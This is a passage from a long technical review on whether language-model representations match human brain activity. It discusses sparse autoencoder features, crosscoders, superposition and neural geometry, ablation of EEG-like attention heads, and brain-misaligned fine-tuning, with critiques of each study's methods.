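The map also seems to conflict with the results from Gemma. Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen in one language region worked equally well in the others, and that features about people stood out at the temporoparietal junction, mostly outside the language network. Guo and colleagues report different preferences for different regions, with social meaning in the inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior temporal lobe. Some of the contrast may arise because their regions include the angular gyrus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which are not among the five in the Gemma study. The significant correlations in the map also span only a narrow range, from 0.119 to 0.141,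 so regions could have slightly different preferences and still share most of their features.

### Features before and after a word

fMRI can't show whether different features matter at different moments within a word. Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, a workshop paper, used ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. When they examined the ordinary dimensions of a language model's vectors, the same ones seemed to matter in every region and at every moment. They attribute this to each dimension mixing several meanings. With SAE features and LASSO, they found different sets of features for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and for activity before and after the start of a word.

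The abstract does not give the number of patients or how much the feature sets overlap. The overlap matters because LASSO can choose different features for the same voxel when the sentences change, as the split-half test with gemma showed. Two regions would therefore get partly different lists even if they responded to the same properties. The lists show a real difference between two regions only if they overlap less than two lists from separate halves of one region's data. The analysis of features that predict activity before a word also needs Schönmann and colleagues' control for the words already spoken.

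### One dictionary for brain and model

All the studies so far fix the dictionary first, using only the language model, and then look for its features in the brain. This can't reveal anything that the brain represents and the model doesn't. A crosscoder avoids the restriction by learning one set of features from two sources at once. Leaving out the offsets, it computes

f = ReLU(W_brain x_brain + W_model x_model),

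x̂_brain = D_brain f, x̂_model = D_model f.

Each source has its own encoder and decoder, but both reconstructions use the same activations f. Researchers developed the method to compare models with each other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for example, compares versions of one language model from different points in its training. It uses the relative length of a feature's decoder vectors to measure how much the feature belongs to each version. If the vector's length is 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other, its relative length is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to the first.

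*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* applies crosscoders to fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. It labels each feature by how much it helps predict the brain data and a language model's vectors. Features for the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while features for colloquial expressions were more often specific to the model.

A simple probe would almost certainly find family words in the language model's vectors, so "specific to the brain" probably means that these words account for a larger share of the variation in brain activity than in the model's vectors. The label "specific to the model" is even harder to interpret, because a colloquial phrase lasts a second or less and may leave too little trace in the fMRI signal. The abstract reports no scores and no comparison between two people's brains. That comparison would be a useful baseline,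 since a crosscoder trained on two brains would presumably also label some features as specific to one of them.

### Simpler dictionaries

Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, got readable features from vectors for single words instead of from SAEs on a transformer's layers. They turned these vectors into a larger, sparse set of "concept atoms" with no negative values, because superposition makes the regression weights on ordinary vectors ambiguous. Suppose a two-number vector encodes time as (1, 0), space as (0, 1) and number as (0.7, 0.7). A voxel with the weights (1, 1) might respond to number, or to both time and space. If each concept has its own entry, the weights can at least represent the difference.

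According to the abstract, the sparse features predicted responses to stories as well as conventional vectors did, and let the researchers separate the overlapping brain maps for time, space and number. These features come from word vectors, which raises the question of how much the SAE results depend on context. Many of the features that predicted brain responses well in Gemma, such as those for scenery, emotions and pronouns, might work almost as well if they came from a list of words. Nobody has shown how much of an SAE's brain score remains after adding such a list to the regression. That control greatly reduced GPT2-XL's contribution in the Pereira data.

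An even simpler approach is to ask questions about the text. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 674 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. Two smaller language models answered every question for each stretch of ten words in more than 20 hours of stories. The answers, coded as 1 or 0, were the features used to predict fMRI responses in three people.

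The average correlation on two held-out stories was 0.116, which was 5% better than BERT's vectors and 7% worse than the best layer of several Llama models. Benara and colleagues report a 26% improvement over an older set of 985 readable features based on which words occur together, but the averages in a later table of the same paper, 0.114 and 0.097, work out to only about 18%. In one participant, 29 questions were enough to outperform the older features.

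The questions picked out some of the same content as the SAE features. The question about physical settings had its largest weights in areas known to respond to places, and scenery was also the most common feature in the Gemma study. The weights for a question about grammatical complexity resembled the language network, but this is limited evidence about grammar because complex sentences are also harder to process and tend to contain rarer words.

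A follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), reduced the list to 35 questions. According to Nastase's review in *Open reviews*, these predicted brain responses about as well as a language model's much larger vectors. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between questions (0.278) and semantic SAE features (0.285).

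The method uses only a language model's answers to these questions, not its internal activations, so equal scores can't show that an SAE has found the model's own units. They do show that a few dozen readable properties capture most of what current fMRI studies can predict.

SAEs still have an advantage in exploration because they can find distinctions that nobody had thought to ask about. Few neuroscientists would have asked how many tokens Gemma splits a sentence into, but this number was among the best predictors of activity in the language network.

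## Does the geometry of model features resemble the brain's population code?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that a language model represents each feature as a direction in its vector space, and that the space holds more features than it has dimensions. Recordings from single neurons in the human brain suggest that directions in their combined activity also carry meaning. Many of these neurons respond to unrelated words, which is consistent with the second assumption but can also occur when that assumption is false.

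### Four claims about geometry

Intrinsic dimension only counts the directions that a layer uses. Interpretability researchers also make claims about where particular concepts lie:

- Related concepts are close together. The vector for "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "Tuesday".
- Relations are directions. The step from "boy" to "girl" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".
- Features overlap, because there are more of them than dimensions (superposition).
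- Some concepts lie on curves. Certain models place the months on a circle, with December next to January, and numbers on a helix.

A circle puts month m at (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12). A helix adds a straight axis. If the circle repeats every ten numbers, number n lies at (n, cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10), so 27 and 37 have the same position on the circle and differ only along the axis.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that brains and language models have both developed a code with the first two properties. In a population code, the pattern of activity across many neurons represents a word, and each neuron contributes only a little. They base their argument on existing research, so their claims depend on the recordings described below.

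### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read out a feature, one multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Readout of A, B and C |
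|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active, too weak when two are active and useless when three are. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time.

The first neuron in this example responds to all three features, positively to A and negatively to B and C. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. They also use the term for neurons that respond to a particular combination, such as a certain word in a certain context. Interpretability researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

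Mixed selectivity doesn't require superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features never interfere. A single neuron can show mixed selectivity, whereas superposition depends on how many features the whole population represents.

### Distances between words

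The first claim, and the easiest to test, is that words far apart in a model also evoke very different neural activity. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* found a weak relation between the two in the left prefrontal cortex. According to *semantic coding* (2024), a set of notes on the paper, the researchers related the activity of 133 units to 300-dimensional word vectors. Differences in activity correlated with distances between the word vectors at r = 0.17, or about 3% of the variance. The correlation with distances in a hierarchy of word meanings was higher, at 0.36.

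Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus while people listened to stories (also presented in the talk *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*). Neural responses to two words differed more when the words were farther apart in contextual models such as BERT. The relation was reversed for static vectors from Word2Vec and, even in contextual models, for words with very similar meanings. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus keeps easily confused words apart. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* also reports that contextual vectors capture the geometry of activity in the inferior frontal gyrus better than static ones do.

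An advantage for contextual vectors over static ones could come partly from timing. Words in the same passage have more similar contextual vectors because they share context, and neural activity recorded within a few seconds also tends to be similar. Static vectors don't change with the passage, so they benefit less. Comparing only words from distant passages would remove most of this problem.

Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe a larger study of 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients, who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts. Distances between the neural responses to nouns correlated with distances between the nouns' GPT-2 vectors, and the correlation was stronger when the analysis included more neurons. Simulated "concept cells", each of which responds to a single concept, showed almost no such correlation.

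The neural distances were also fairly stable across stories. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances in one correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with about zero for mismatched words. This comparison uses no language model, so it shows that the hippocampus has a repeatable geometry but not that a model shares it.

The geometry may carry over between languages. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* examined hippocampal neurons in a small group of people who were equally fluent in English and Spanish. The distances between words were similar in the two languages, but the neurons represented the words along different axes in each language. Multilingual BERT showed the same pattern.

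### Why regression and similarity analysis can disagree

The bilingual result shows that whether two geometries match can depend on the method used to compare them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only distances, so it would find a match between English and Spanish. A regression fitted to the responses to English words would probably predict those to Spanish words badly, because the axes differ between the two languages.

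The opposite can happen when two systems weight the same axes differently. Suppose a brain region represents three words as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and a model represents them as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5). A regression can predict the region perfectly by multiplying the model's second number by 0.2. But the distances between the words are 3, 1 and 3.2 in the region and 3, 5 and 5.8 in the model, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.5.

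The two methods often agree. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied both to fMRI from 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, which they saw in sentences, word clouds and pictures. By either method, all 15 models significantly matched activity in brain regions that responded consistently to a concept across formats. The regression result may be inflated, because each concept appeared several times in each format. Unless the researchers held out whole concepts, the regression could have predicted the response to one sentence from the response to another about the same concept.

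### Superposition can hide a match

Both methods can also give low scores to systems that represent exactly the same features. The table shows two ways of fitting four features into two neurons.

| Feature | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Feature A is farthest from C in system 1 but farthest from B in system 2. If each stimulus activates one feature, the two sets of distances correlate at −0.5, and a regression from one system to the other explains only half the variance. But a regression from the four separate features can reproduce either system exactly.

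Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived a general version of this result. If the matrix A turns a system's features into neural activity, then G = AᵀA lists how much each pair of feature directions overlaps. For two systems with the same uncorrelated features,

RSA score ≈ Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The features themselves have dropped out, and only the way each system arranges them matters. If both systems fit the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons at random, the expected score is about 0.09. Regression scores fell in a similar way in the simulations. Two systems that shared only some of their features could even score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair was more compressed.

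Brains and language models may not arrange features independently, though. If both place related concepts close together, their features will overlap in similar ways and the score will fall less.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether SAEs can recover hidden matches. They first trained pairs of tiny networks to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, but learned to combine the features differently. Replacing neurons with SAE features made the two networks' units much easier to match, except in the 8-neuron networks, which had fewer features in common.

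The results for larger networks all come from vision. Longon and colleagues found that SAE features improved one-to-one matches between image classifiers in deep layers but worsened them in an intermediate layer of ResNet50, a standard image network. They then predicted fMRI responses in higher visual areas when people viewed photographs. In one person, SAE features raised the brain score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer, and results were similar in three others. They acknowledge that the SAE might have created useful new features instead of separating old ones. Using SAE features on both sides of a regression between two networks usually lowered the scores, probably because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

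Liu and colleagues also found that SAE features from one vision model usually predicted another's activations better than the first model's ordinary activations did. But they had trained the SAEs to reconstruct both models from either one's features, so the training directly encouraged this result.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, looked for the single SAE feature that best matched each voxel in the visual cortex, instead of fitting a regression. They report similarities of up to 0.76, the figure for the best voxel in the best of eight people. The average voxel's best match was 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the predictions of a fitted encoding model. With 9,000 images, choosing the best of several hundred thousand unrelated features would give only about 0.05, so the average match is modest but well above chance. Features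 that matched areas for faces, bodies or scenes also tended to respond to images of those things.

The same benefit has not appeared in language data. In Lepori and colleagues' study, SAE features predicted fMRI responses to sentences about as well as ordinary vectors did. Superposition may lower language models' brain-prediction scores, but undoing it with an SAE hasn't yet raised them.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

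Yan and Hayden think their hippocampal recordings support the idea that the brain itself uses superposition. They divided the neurons' activity into 13 patterns and examined the words that went most strongly with each. The words were more closely related than expected by chance in only one pattern, no more or less related in eight, and less related in four. On a scale from 0 (a neuron fires equally for all words) to 1 (it fires for only one), the average neuron scored 0.37.

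They also used GPT-2's vectors to predict each neuron's preferences across 50,000 nouns, far more than the patients heard, and found several separate peaks per neuron. The main regression assigns each neuron one direction in GPT-2's space, and even a random direction would probably favour nouns from several unrelated groups. Repeating the analysis with random directions would show how much of the pattern comes from the neurons.

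The recordings are good evidence of mixed selectivity but provide little evidence for or against superposition. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that the hippocampus represents more features than its activity has dimensions. A sample of 498 neurons out of millions can't establish either number.

The neurons' responses also depended on context. Yan and Hayden compared regressions based on the word alone, on the word plus its context, and on an interaction between the two, which lets context change which words a neuron responds to most strongly. The interaction regression fitted best at nearly every context length, and about a quarter of all neurons showed a significant effect only in that regression.

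Studies of people, places and pictures have found much less of this. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to that person or place, 97% did so regardless of the story, and fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a specific combination. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* found that largely separate neurons represented pictures and the questions that went with them, and that only 50 neurons represented particular combinations of the two.

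These experiments tested for clear responses to a few familiar things, while a regression over thousands of words can detect slight changes in firing. Yan and Hayden suggest another explanation, that the brain may use dedicated neurons for isolated concepts and shared ones for ordinary speech. Playing stories to patients whose concept cells are already identified would help distinguish the two explanations.

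### Context as a weighted sum

An attention head changes a word's vector by adding a weighted sum of information from other words. The preprint *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* reports a similar pattern in hippocampal neurons, whose response to a word resembled a weighted sum of the static vectors for that word and the words around it. The weights correlated with a language model's attention weights.

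Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* and worried that the results might only reflect the similarity of neighbouring words. The researchers had estimated the chance level by shuffling individual words, which destroys this similarity and makes the estimate too low. Nastase also suspected that they had split the data into random words instead of continuous stretches, and noted that some effects were small, such as one significant result of z = 0.65 ± 1.5.

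Attention weights need to predict neural activity better than control weights that depend only on the distance between words. If attention and the brain's traces of earlier words both tend to fade with distance, the two will correlate even if the brain doesn't select relevant words as an attention head does.

The study has since appeared in a journal as Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*. Nastase had suggested "linguistic" because the neurons also track a word's position in its clause, which is not part of the word's meaning.

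### Analogies as directions

The most direct test of linear directions comes from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas while people listened to podcasts. If gender is a direction in neural activity, then

response to "girl" − response to "boy" ≈ response to "queen" − response to "king".

Suppose two neurons fire at rates of (5, 2) for "boy", (7, 3) for "girl", (4, 8) for "king" and (6, 9) for "queen". Going from "boy" to "girl" changes the rates by (2, 1), and so does going from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Zhu and colleagues found consistent directions for 15 kinds of relation, including gender, singular and plural, and opposites. For pronouns, the directions for properties such as person and number could be combined in any order. The neurons that contributed most to one relation tended to contribute less to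 others.

This is the closest match so far between a finding about model geometry and human neurons, but some of the directions may not represent meaning. The plural direction might reflect sound, because English plurals usually end in the same few sounds. The direction from "he" to "him" might reflect word position, because the two words differ in their usual place in a clause as well as in grammatical case, and hippocampal neurons appear to track that place. Researchers could compare pronouns in similar positions and test whether the plural direction also fits irregular nouns such as "mice". The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how exact the parallelograms are.

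An earlier fMRI study, *Analogy-Related Information Can be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction* (Wu, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), found that adding and subtracting activity patterns for single words recovered information about analogies, such as teacher is to chalk as mechanic is to wrench. The participants were not solving analogies at the time. Neither study shows that the brain uses these directions to understand words.

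### Circles and helices

The evidence for circular features is much less direct. The preprint by Katlowitz and colleagues reports that hippocampal neurons encode word position partly with a frequency-based code, as some transformers do with waves of different lengths. This code is periodic, but it represents a word's place in a clause rather than a concept such as a month. Yan and Hayden looked for a hexagonal pattern in their maps of word meaning, like the one in grid cells, which track an animal's location. They found none, but a circle of months would not produce such a pattern.

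A direct test could present the names of the months in random order and compare the neural distances between them. On a circle, months that are d steps apart have a distance of

2 sin(πd/12),

which is 0.52 for neighbours, including December and January, and 2 for months half a year apart. On a straight line, December and January would be the most distant pair. Finding those two close together would not be enough, since both are winter months in much of the world, so the other pairs would have to fit as well.

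A helix is harder to test. If its radius is more than about 4.3 times the step along the axis from one number to the next, 27 should evoke activity more similar to that for 37 than to that for 32, although 32 is closer in size. But "twenty-seven" and "thirty-seven" also share a word, and their numerals share a digit, which could explain the similarity. Researchers could avoid this by having people work out the numbers. One set of trials could use 30 − 3 and 40 − 3, and another could use 21 + 6 and 32 + 5. Researchers would then compare 27 from one set with 37 from the other.

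## Are the brain-like parts of a model the parts it uses?

In the most direct test, Pinier and colleagues removed the attention heads that most resembled human EEG. This did much less damage than removing heads selected for their effect on the answer, but somewhat more than removing random heads. Several other experiments seem to show a closer link between how brain-like a unit is and how useful it is, but they selected units differently or measured a different outcome.

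### A pattern task for people and models

The EEG data come from an earlier study by Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*. Twenty-five people saw rows of seven icons and chose the eighth from four options. Every row followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, or ABCDDCB, where it is A. The icons changed from trial to trial, so only the abstract pattern repeated. People chose correctly 82% of the time.

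An eye tracker recorded when a person's gaze landed on an icon, and the researchers kept the next 600 milliseconds of EEG from 17 electrodes at the front of the head. They averaged these recordings over people and trials to get one signal for each of the eight patterns. The brain target consists only of the dissimilarities between the 28 pairs of patterns, each calculated as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two signals.

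The models received the same patterns, written as words or symbols. For example, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should continue with "risk". Unlike the people, the models saw three solved examples of the same pattern before each problem.

### Three scores for every head

A head's brain score is the rank correlation between the 28 EEG dissimilarities and the 28 dissimilarities computed from the head's outputs. The other two scores come from interpretability research and use no brain data.

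One is a patching score based on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studied how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The researchers shuffled the examples so that the pairs no longer matched, which made the task hard to infer. They then used activation patching, replacing one head's output with its average output on correctly paired prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the result a function vector. Adding it to prompts with no examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, so these few heads carry much of the information that tells the model which task to do.

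The third score measures whether a head represents the abstract concept regardless of how the problem is presented. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, each in three formats: English examples, examples in another language and multiple choice. They looked for heads whose outputs for the same relation were similar in every format, and called the sum of those heads' outputs a concept vector. In four models, at most four of the top 20 concept heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads.

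The two kinds of vector also affect the model differently. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the word "salty" in a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations, then added a vector for "opposite". The table shows what each vector made more likely.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
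| French examples | the beginnings of French words for "sweet" | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

The function vector thus mixes the relation with the format of the examples. The concept vector is more abstract, but it changed the model's answers less than the function vector did when the formats matched. So even without brain data, the heads that best represent a concept are mostly not the ones that most affect the answer.

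### What happened when the heads were removed

Pinier and colleagues computed all three scores for every head in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.077. Brain and concept scores correlated at 0.10 on average, but the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every Qwen model trained to follow instructions.

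The near-zero correlation with patching scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Opiełka and colleagues found that only a few heads have a measurable effect on the answer, so most of a ranking by effect is noise. Even if 2% of a model's heads mattered, those same heads were the most brain-like, and the rest were in random order, the rank correlation across all heads would be only about 0.06. Removing heads is a much better test because it shows how the top heads in each ranking affect the answer.

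The researchers set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, starting with the highest-ranked and adding more at each step. They compared the accuracy at each step with the average accuracy after five random removals of the same size.

| Ranking used for removal | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function vectors) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
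| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads (of 5,120) with the highest patching scores cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the guessing rate of 25%. Removing heads by brain score in that model did about as much damage as removing them at random. But in 15 of the 17 models tested, removal by brain score did more damage than random removal, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed.

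The patching score predictably did better, since it selects heads for their effect on the answer to these same patterns. The comparison with random heads is a fairer test of the brain score, and the brain-like heads have a modest advantage there. A few models also had little accuracy to lose. The two smallest Qwen models answered only 25% and 29.5% of the problems correctly with all their heads intact.

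### Heads that attend where people look

Of the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, most attend more to either a symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, or symbols that recur. Pinier and colleagues called these "novelty heads" and "repetition heads" and searched for both in all 17 models.

Novelty heads also resemble people in which icons they attend to. The correlation between their attention and how long people looked at each icon averaged 0.37 and was positive in every model, while the correlation for repetition heads was negative (−0.29). Both figures are adjusted for general preferences for certain positions, so they compare how attention shifts from one pattern to another. Without that adjustment, both correlations were slightly negative. The match with gaze came mostly from the five of the eight patterns in which the icon that occurs once is also the answer.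 People and heads may therefore be drawn to the icon because it occurs once or because it is the answer, and these patterns can't show which.

Despite both resemblances, the models seemed to depend very little on the novelty heads. Removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Across the 17 models, removing novelty heads was usually less harmful than removing random ones, and never more than 0.3 points worse. The results were similar on eight tasks that included prose, retrieval and working out what a pronoun refers to. Pinier and colleagues suggest that such attention may be a by-product. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it always attends to something, even when its output hardly affects the answer.

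Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy more, by up to 11.2 points beyond the drop from removing random heads. Repetition heads tend to have high concept scores, so the researchers tested whether the model's representation of the pattern depends on them. When they removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later concept heads every time.

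The controls in that last test raise a problem for the whole ranking experiment. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads from similar layers, accuracy fell by 15 points, far more than when they removed the repetition heads. They also needed to remove only 25 other heads, spread over the same layers, to do about as much damage as removing the 130 repetition heads. So when the layers match, repetition heads look less important than either novelty heads or the other heads. The random removals in the main experiment did not match layers, so some of the differences between the rankings, including the modest advantage of the brain-like heads, may reflect which layers lose heads first under each ranking.

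### How good is the brain target?

The 28 EEG dissimilarities may be mostly noise. If so, a ranking based on them would be close to random, and we could learn nothing about brain-like heads from its small effect. In the 2025 study, correlations between the same kind of EEG signal and whole layers of eight models were between 0.17 and 0.25, and none was significant (p from 0.12 to 0.20). EEG from just before the button press and from the pauses between trials gave correlations near or below zero, which the researchers took as a sign that the weak positive correlations might be real. But they compared all eight models with the same EEG data, so the agreement between models isn't eight separate confirmations.

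Some of the selected heads may match the brain data only by chance. Even if no head resembled the brain, the top 20 of 5,120 would score above roughly 0.5, because rank correlations over 28 unrelated values have a standard deviation of about 0.19. One could test how much this matters by shuffling the pattern labels of the EEG signals, ranking the heads again and repeating the removals. If the shuffled target also produced losses of about 12.8 points, the brain data would have contributed nothing.

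The target also covers only one aspect of brain activity. Pinier and colleagues combined everyone's EEG into one group average, weighted towards people with more data. The signal follows eye movements over a row of pictures, so it may reflect looking, attention and difficulty as much as reasoning. They note that other electrodes, other time windows or fMRI might pick out different heads. Their result is good evidence that resemblance to this signal is a poor guide to which parts a model uses, but weaker evidence about resemblance to the brain in general.

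### Units that respond to language

The best-known evidence for the opposite conclusion is *The LLM Language Network* (2025), in which AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, each 12 items long. They treated each number in the residual stream after every layer as a unit, which gave 131,072 units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They then used a t-test to compare the size of each unit's activation for sentences and for nonwords, and defined the model's "language network" as the units with the largest difference.

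Setting 0.125% of the units to zero clearly lowered scores on three collections of language tests, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% set to zero, the models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". One repeated "fool" over and over, but the same model still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was set to zero instead.

Like the brain's language network, the language units responded most to sentences and less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences made of invented words. They also predicted fMRI responses better than random units did, though mainly when the regression used few units. A larger random sample of the residual stream probably contains most of the same information.

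*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers another explanation for the damage. A few units in a language model have unusually large activations, and setting them to zero can wreck the output, whatever their function. A test that looks for large differences in activation may well select these units, while a random sample will mostly miss them. Repeating "fool" fits this explanation at least as well as a loss of language. Replacing each unit's activation with its average, and comparing the language units with random units that have similarly large activations, would help to rule it out.

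The experiment also can't show that the damage is limited to language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails every test because it can't understand the questions. They used neuroscientists' tests for demanding reasoning and theory of mind to look for separate units for each ability. Removing the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of the ten models, and removing the theory-of-mind units did in only four.

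### Training a model to match the brain less well

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the whole model instead of removing parts of it. They started from BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, and used fMRI recordings of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or a set of radio stories. Each model got an extra output that learned to predict the recordings. The training then used this output's errors in reverse:

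change to the model = −0.1 × (gradient of the text loss) + 10 × (gradient of the brain loss),

where the brain loss is the negative of the average squared correlation between predicted and recorded voxels. The extra output keeps looking for information about the brain recordings in the model's vectors, and the model keeps changing so that there is less to find. The text loss keeps its word prediction intact. Squaring the correlation closes a loophole, because a model whose predictions were exactly upside down would still contain the information.

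A control model went through the same training with the fMRI images in random order. Merlin and Toneva compared the two models only where the procedure had worked, meaning the brain score had dropped significantly but word prediction on the story had not. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, it worked for six of eight participants.

They then trained probes on both models for more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. A model won a dataset if its probes were significantly more accurate over six repetitions. Overall, the control models won significantly more often than the brain-misaligned ones. For GPT-2, however, the difference narrowly missed significance for *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the brain match. When they averaged over all models and recordings, no single area of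 language showed a significant difference.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need brain alignment for linguistic competence. Their probes support a narrower claim, because probes detect information in a model without showing that the model uses it. The only ability they tested directly was word prediction, and their design required the two models to be similarly good at it. The misaligned models therefore lost information that predicts brain activity, and some linguistic information, without getting detectably worse at word prediction, the task language models are trained on.

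The control also doesn't show whether the result is specific to brain data. fMRI responses to a story depend largely on what the words mean, so a model trained to remove everything related to those responses will also lose some meaning. When the images are in random order, there is nothing to remove, and training puts less pressure on the control model to change. A better comparison would train a model to remove some other signal that depends on the text, such as static word vectors blurred in time like fMRI. If that did equal damage, the losses would come from removing information about the text in general.

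Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better. These brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting, which a loss of information can't explain. But the original models did better than the brain-tuned ones in some settings.

### Starting from parts that the model uses

Another approach is to first find the components a model relies on for a task, then test whether its match with the brain depends on them. Sagimbayeva and Dong did this for sentiment. They took 92 sentences from the *Harry Potter* chapter and wrote a version of each with the opposite sentiment, for example by changing "a boy he hated more than Dudley" to "a boy he loved more than Dudley". They copied activations from the altered text into a run on the original and looked for heads where this lowered the model's accuracy at judging sentiment by more than 5%.

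In a GPT-2 fine-tuned on tweet sentiment, copying all the selected sentiment heads at once reduced accuracy by about 70%, while copying random heads from the same layers had no meaningful effect. The researchers then used the model's last layer to predict the fMRI responses of eight readers. Copying the sentiment heads lowered the brain score, but the effect did not differ significantly from that of copying the random heads, which raised the score by a small but statistically significant amount.

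This test is too weak to support either answer. The models could hardly do the task. The best of the three got 64 of 92 sentences right, and answering "negative" every time would have got 63. The test also used the last layer, which is a poor choice because brain scores usually peak well before it. And sentiment may account for only a small part of the brain's response to a whole chapter, in which case even a perfect set of sentiment heads would change the score very little.

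*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to whole languages. The researchers disabled units in six multilingual models and measured where predictions of fMRI responses got worse. Disabling units shared across languages weakened predictions over wide areas, while disabling units specific to one language affected small, scattered patches, mostly within the language network. The maps for single languages show only where the effect was relatively large, because the researchers rescaled every map to the same range before combining them.

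### The same division of labour, without brain recordings

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have the clearest evidence of separate working parts. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that activate different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated every feed-forward neuron's contribution in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters:

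contribution = (activation on problem 1 − activation on problem 2) × (effect of a small change in the activation on the answer).

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on one problem and 0.5 on the other, and raising it by one unit would favour the right answer by 0.4, its contribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest contributions. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

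To test the neurons' role, the researchers replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with their activations from the alternative problem, then measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

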